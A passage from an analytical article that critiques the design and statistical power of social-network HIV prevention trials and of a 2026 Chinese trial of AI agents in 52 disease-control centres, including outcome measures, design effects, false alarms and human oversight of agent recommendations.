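The intervals may also be too narrow. The analysis allowed for repeated answers from the same person, but Rice and colleagues don't describe any allowance for people in one network changing together, which is what a peer-leader programme tries to achieve. If answers within a network of m people have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of

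$$1 + (m - 1)\rho.$$

On average, about 60 people per network answered each survey. If answers within a network had a correlation of only 0.02, the variance would increase by a factor of about 2.2, and the interval around the algorithm's 0.67 would run from roughly 0.39 to 1.14, which includes no effect.

All outcomes were self-reported. People who had spent weeks hearing about condoms from leaders the researchers had trained may have been more inclined to give the answers the researchers wanted. Participants with no recent partners counted as having had no sex without a condom, so the measure could not distinguish having less sex from using more condoms.

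Measuring infections would have avoided these problems, but the trial was far too small for that. If 1% of homeless young people caught HIV each year, an arm of 250 people would average fewer than one new infection in three months. To reliably detect a halving of that rate, a trial would need about 8,700 person-years of follow-up, even before allowing for networks.

### Later tests of the same idea

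There seems to be no published replication of the Los Angeles trial. The team piloted a similar approach to violence prevention among homeless young people and explored one for suicide prevention among college students. In 2021 it planned to make CHANGE available online to community agencies for free.

The closest later test in a city was in Mumbai and used only the friend-sampling part of CHANGE. In *Algorithms for seeding social networks*, Alexander, Forastiere and colleagues randomly assigned 50 residential buildings, with 2,491 participating women, to four groups in a trial promoting iron-fortified salt, which helps prevent anaemia. In three groups, a fifth of the women got the intervention. These were random women in one group, friends of random women in another, and pairs of a random woman and her friend in the third. The fourth group got no intervention.

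| Who got the intervention | Redeemed a coupon for the salt | Reported buying the salt |
|---|---|---|
| Friends of random women | 13.6% | 21.1% |
| Pairs of friends | 11.2% | 21.7% |
| Random women | 9.1% | 12.7% |
| Nobody | 0% | 6.7% |

Of the two friend-based methods, the friends method did significantly better than random choice only on coupons, and the pairs method only on purchases. Still, this study is better evidence than the Los Angeles trial that the choice of people matters, because the researchers randomised whole buildings and compared both methods with choosing people at random.

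Airoldi and Christakis ran a much larger trial of the friend method in 176 Honduran villages, with 24,702 people and a 22-month programme on maternal and child health. Choosing friends reduced the number of households needed to reach a given level of uptake across a village. Knowledge spread more easily than behaviour, as it seems to have done in Los Angeles. The villages were isolated, however, so people there probably have fewer contacts outside the network than young people in Los Angeles do.

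With the friend method, a drop-in centre could ask a few random visitors to name a friend and then train the friends, without any software. CHANGE would have to work better than this to be worth using, and nobody has compared the two in a trial. One way to improve CHANGE would be to drop its assumption that everyone is equally persuasive. *Identifying Key Influencers using an Egocentric Network-based Randomized Design* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) identifies which kinds of people influence others, using trials that randomly assign some people to training and then measure the behaviour of their untrained friends. The paper demonstrates the method on an HIV peer-education study.

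## A Chinese trial of AI agents in 52 disease-control centres

A trial that Peking University registered in 2026 tests a set of AI agents in 52 Chinese disease-control centres, the local offices that investigate outbreaks and organise the response. Each centre is one randomly assigned group, so the trial has 52 groups, compared with nine in Los Angeles. Few tools of this kind have been properly tested. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review, describes the evidence for agents in public health monitoring as "largely conceptual". *Development framework of key technical toolkit for risk assessment* proposes a similar toolkit for China's largest cities, which its designers would evaluate with past cases and questionnaires.

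The trial's registry entry has the number NCT07678619, and Tundra Space's *Smart Analysis and Decision-Making for Emerging Infectious Diseases* reproduces it. The centres serve cities, districts and counties in Guangdong, Zhejiang, Hubei, Sichuan and Shanghai, and about 780 of their staff will take part. Some centres use the agents alongside their routine work for three months, while the others carry on as usual. The toolkit has four agents:

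- The data-knowledge agent looks for early signs of an outbreak, using the record of past events.
- The assessment agent estimates how serious the risk is.
- The decision agent helps staff choose emergency measures.
- The evaluation agent simulates the effects of those measures and assesses the response.

The entry dates from 1 July 2026, before the trial's planned start on 17 July, so it contains no results. It gives two end dates, 31 July 2027 and December 2027. Both are long after a three-month test starting in July 2026 would finish, so the centres may start at different times. The timing matters because a test that ran only from July to October would cover much of Guangdong's dengue season but miss winter flu.

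### Hours from noticing to deciding

The primary outcome is response time, the hours between staff perceiving a risk and completing a decision about it. The secondary outcomes are user satisfaction, socioeconomic benefits and "epidemic control effectiveness", which the entry does not define. The researchers will use data aggregated by district or county, so epidemic control effectiveness could include case counts, but the entry mentions neither cases nor hospital admissions. The trial's main result will therefore show how quickly staff make decisions, but not how good those decisions are.

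Response time could also mislead about speed, because it is measured from when staff learn of a possible outbreak, and one of the agents is meant to change when that happens. Suppose a cluster of fevers begins in two similar districts. In the district without the toolkit, staff notice it on day 6 and decide on a response 48 hours later, on day 8. In the other, an alert reaches staff on day 2, but they take 72 hours to decide because the evidence is still thin, so they decide on day 5. The toolkit has brought the decision forward by three days, but the trial would record the response as 24 hours slower.

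The average response time can also make the toolkit look better than it is. If the toolkit raises nine trivial alerts that staff dismiss in an hour each, and one real alert that takes 48 hours, the average is under 6 hours, even though staff responded to the real outbreak no faster than before. Measuring from an event the toolkit can't affect, such as the first patient's symptoms, would fix both problems.

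Staff will know whether they have the toolkit, so if they record their own times, enthusiasm for a new tool could lead them to record shorter ones. Automatic time stamps would help, as would a panel that judged the decisions without knowing which centres had made them.

A smaller study in Shanghai did use such a panel, though its members may have known which plans were written with the system. In *EpiPlanAgent*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a language-model system that turns a short outbreak report into a list of tasks, each with a deadline and a responsible office. They recruited 25 public health and emergency professionals and wrote 16 scenarios covering eight diseases. Three experts scored each plan by the share of essential actions it included. Plans written with the system scored 82.4% and took 1.5 minutes, compared with 68.7% and 24.5 minutes for plans written by hand.

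The improvement in quality is hard to interpret. The system drew on a database of official guidance, and the experts' checklist came from national guidelines, so the test mostly measured how well each method reproduced official guidance. All the scenarios also involved diseases in the database. The system's first drafts scored 78.0%, and its final score came after a round of simulated expert feedback.

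The time saving is real but may be small compared with the time a centre takes to reach a decision. If a centre takes 48 hours because it is waiting for laboratory results, meetings and higher-level approval, 23 minutes is less than 1% of the total.

### How much 780 people count for

Colleagues share a manager, a workload and a local epidemic, so the variance formula from the Los Angeles trial, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, applies here too. Statisticians call the result the *design effect*. There are 15 staff per centre on average. The registry entry gives no figure for the correlation within centres, but if it is 0.05, then

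$$1 + 14 \times 0.05 = 1.7, \qquad \frac{780}{1.7} \approx 459.$$

The trial's 780 participants would provide as much information as 459 unrelated people randomised individually. If half the centres get the toolkit, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.20 if all 780 people were independent. That is adequate for outcomes that vary from person to person, such as how staff rate their tools.

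That calculation is wrong for response time, though, because the 15 people at a centre share one decision about an outbreak. If they all report on that decision, the correlation is close to 1, the design effect is 15, and 780 people count as 52. The trial could then reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of response times were 24 hours, the toolkit would have to save about 19 hours for the trial to detect the effect reliably. Centres that faced several outbreaks would add some information, but a centre with no outbreak in its three months would add none.

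Recruiting more staff at the same centres would help little. Even with a correlation of 0.05 between staff at the same centre, 100 staff in each of the 52 centres, or 5,200 people, would be equivalent to about 874 independent participants. Doubling the number of centres and keeping 15 staff in each would require 1,560 people, equivalent to about 918 independent participants.

### What it would take to measure disease

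A faster decision can improve health because infections multiply while officials deliberate. If cases double every five days, deciding 24 hours sooner means about 13% fewer infections at the time of the decision (2^(−1/5) ≈ 0.87). If the measures then work equally well, the whole outbreak will be about 13% smaller. A toolkit that halved a 48-hour response time, which would be an excellent result for this trial, might therefore prevent about one case in eight.

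The number of centres needed to detect such an effect depends mainly on how much infection rates differ between districts. Call the standard deviation of those rates, divided by their average, *k*. For a proportional reduction in cases *e*, an 80% chance of detection requires roughly

$$1 + 7.84\,k^2\,\frac{1 + (1-e)^2}{e^2}$$

centres in each arm. This leaves out the random variation in case numbers within a district, which would push the requirement up. The table gives the total for both arms.

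| Reduction in cases | Centres needed if *k* = 0.5 | Centres needed if *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 410 | About 1,630 |
| 25% | 100 | 394 |
| 50% | 22 | 82 |

A *k* of 1 or more is plausible for diseases such as dengue, which can cause many cases in a few districts and few in most others. With 52 centres, the trial could reliably detect only a reduction of about 34% or more if *k* is 0.5, or 60% or more if it is 1. The E-Dengue team in Vietnam hopes for a reduction of 16–25%. A finding of "no significant difference in cases" from the Chinese trial would therefore be very weak evidence that the AI agents had no effect on cases. A significant drop would also call for caution, because a trial this small tends to reach significance only when chance has exaggerated the effect.

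Running the trial for more seasons could reduce the number of centres needed. If different districts have outbreaks each year, averaging over four seasons halves *k* and cuts that number by about three quarters. If the same districts have outbreaks every year, the researchers could instead pair districts with similar histories and randomise within each pair. Neither approach corrects for spillover between neighbouring districts or for the extra cases recorded when a toolkit prompts more testing.

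### Noticing outbreaks sooner

Earlier detection is probably the bigger benefit. *An Open-Source Data Driven Hybrid Modeling System for Infectious Disease Surveillance*, by Zhang, Cui and colleagues, reports pilots of a warning system in China. The paper appeared in February 2026 in the Chinese disease-control agency's journal, but Peking University researchers led the work. The system contains no AI agents. It combines epidemic models with neural networks, and its inputs include searches, social media, travel, weather and virus genomes.

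Across the pilots, the system detected 30 of 36 officially confirmed events and raised nine false alarms, for a sensitivity of 83% and a precision of 77%. The median warning came 9.3 days before the first official confirmation. On the same assumptions as before, acting 9.3 days sooner would mean about 72% fewer infections when the measures began, a difference large enough to detect even with 52 centres. But officials would have to act on an unconfirmed alert, and the trial's time measurement doesn't count any early warning from the toolkit.

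These figures are weaker than they look. The researchers set the alarm threshold to give at least 70% precision, so the 77% partly reflects tuning. The charted alerts run from 2015 to 2024, which suggests the system was tested mostly on past data. Official confirmation is also a late benchmark, since local doctors may suspect an outbreak days before a laboratory confirms it.

The only city in the pilots was Yantai, a port in Shandong province where imported cases had set off distinct waves of COVID-19. The forecasts there were 92% accurate, with accuracies of 88% for the timing of the peak and 91% for its size. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the forecasts with a simple baseline or with the work of an office that lacked the system.

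*EpiGuard* uses an agent that collects official figures, picks a forecasting model from a pool of more than 30 and writes a report. Its developers tested it on five Chinese series of positive-test rates and ten US series of case counts. Its errors were lower than those of the next-best system, by 9.7% on the Chinese data and 14.0% on the US data. On the Chinese data, however, using one model from the pool, Toto 2.0, every time gave slightly better results than EpiGuard. EpiGuard picks the model with the smallest error over the most recent four weeks, a period so short that a mediocre model can easily come first by chance.

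The developers scored EpiGuard's forecasts but not the risk ratings that a health office would act on. One trigger for a rating of WARNING or above is that a disease's latest figure is in the top quarter of its past figures. If the future resembles the past, that trigger alone will fire for a given disease in about a quarter of weeks. An office watching 20 diseases would have about five at WARNING or above in an average week, and its staff would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

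### Who checks the agents

*AI Agents and Epidemic Intelligence on Respiratory Infectious Diseases* (Yang, Shan and colleagues, March 2026) proposes using AI agents as "24/7 digital epidemiologists" and works through a hypothetical outbreak. One agent links social media posts about coughs and dying poultry to an unidentified virus in sewage. Another estimates that each infected person could soon infect more than 2.5 others. A third drafts alerts, and a fourth suggests closing the district's live poultry markets. Officials review the drafts and suggestions before acting on them.

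The paper has no trial data, but Yang and colleagues are candid about what could go wrong. They argue that bureaucracy and politics often make health authorities miss the short period when action would help, and that faster analysis can't fix this. The doctor in the Vietnamese dengue pilot, for example, didn't dare act without the ministry's instructions. Yang and colleagues also recommend *shadow testing*, in which agents run alongside the existing system without sending out alerts. Like the locked flu forecasts, this avoids contamination from training data. Before any centre relied on the toolkit, shadow testing would also have shown the Peking University team how many false alarms to expect.

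The European Commission's *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026), a summary of exploratory work at its Joint Research Centre, reports that AI can pull together scattered outbreak information faster than manual review, but concludes that such tools still need human oversight before they are used in real surveillance. The US CDC's *Considerations for Agentic Research in Public Health* is more positive about a narrower use. An internal evaluation in 2025 found research agents well suited to jobs such as summarising the literature on a new threat or comparing laws across jurisdictions, where a mistake does less immediate harm.

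Oversight takes time, so it works against the trial's primary outcome. Staff who approve every recommendation without reading it will have the shortest response times. Yang and colleagues call this tendency *automation bias*, and warn that staff who rely on agents for years may lose the ability to interpret raw data. In the Shanghai study, finalising a plan took 1.5 minutes, which leaves little time for checking.

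The researchers could test for this without waiting for an outbreak. They could give every participant a written drill that includes advice with a planted error, such as a quarantine period for the wrong disease. Centres in the control group would see the advice as a colleague's draft, and the others would see it as the toolkit's. Each person would answer alone, so the assumed correlation of 0.05 would be much more reasonable than it is for response time. With 780 staff, the trial could detect a difference of about 13 percentage points in the share who caught the error.
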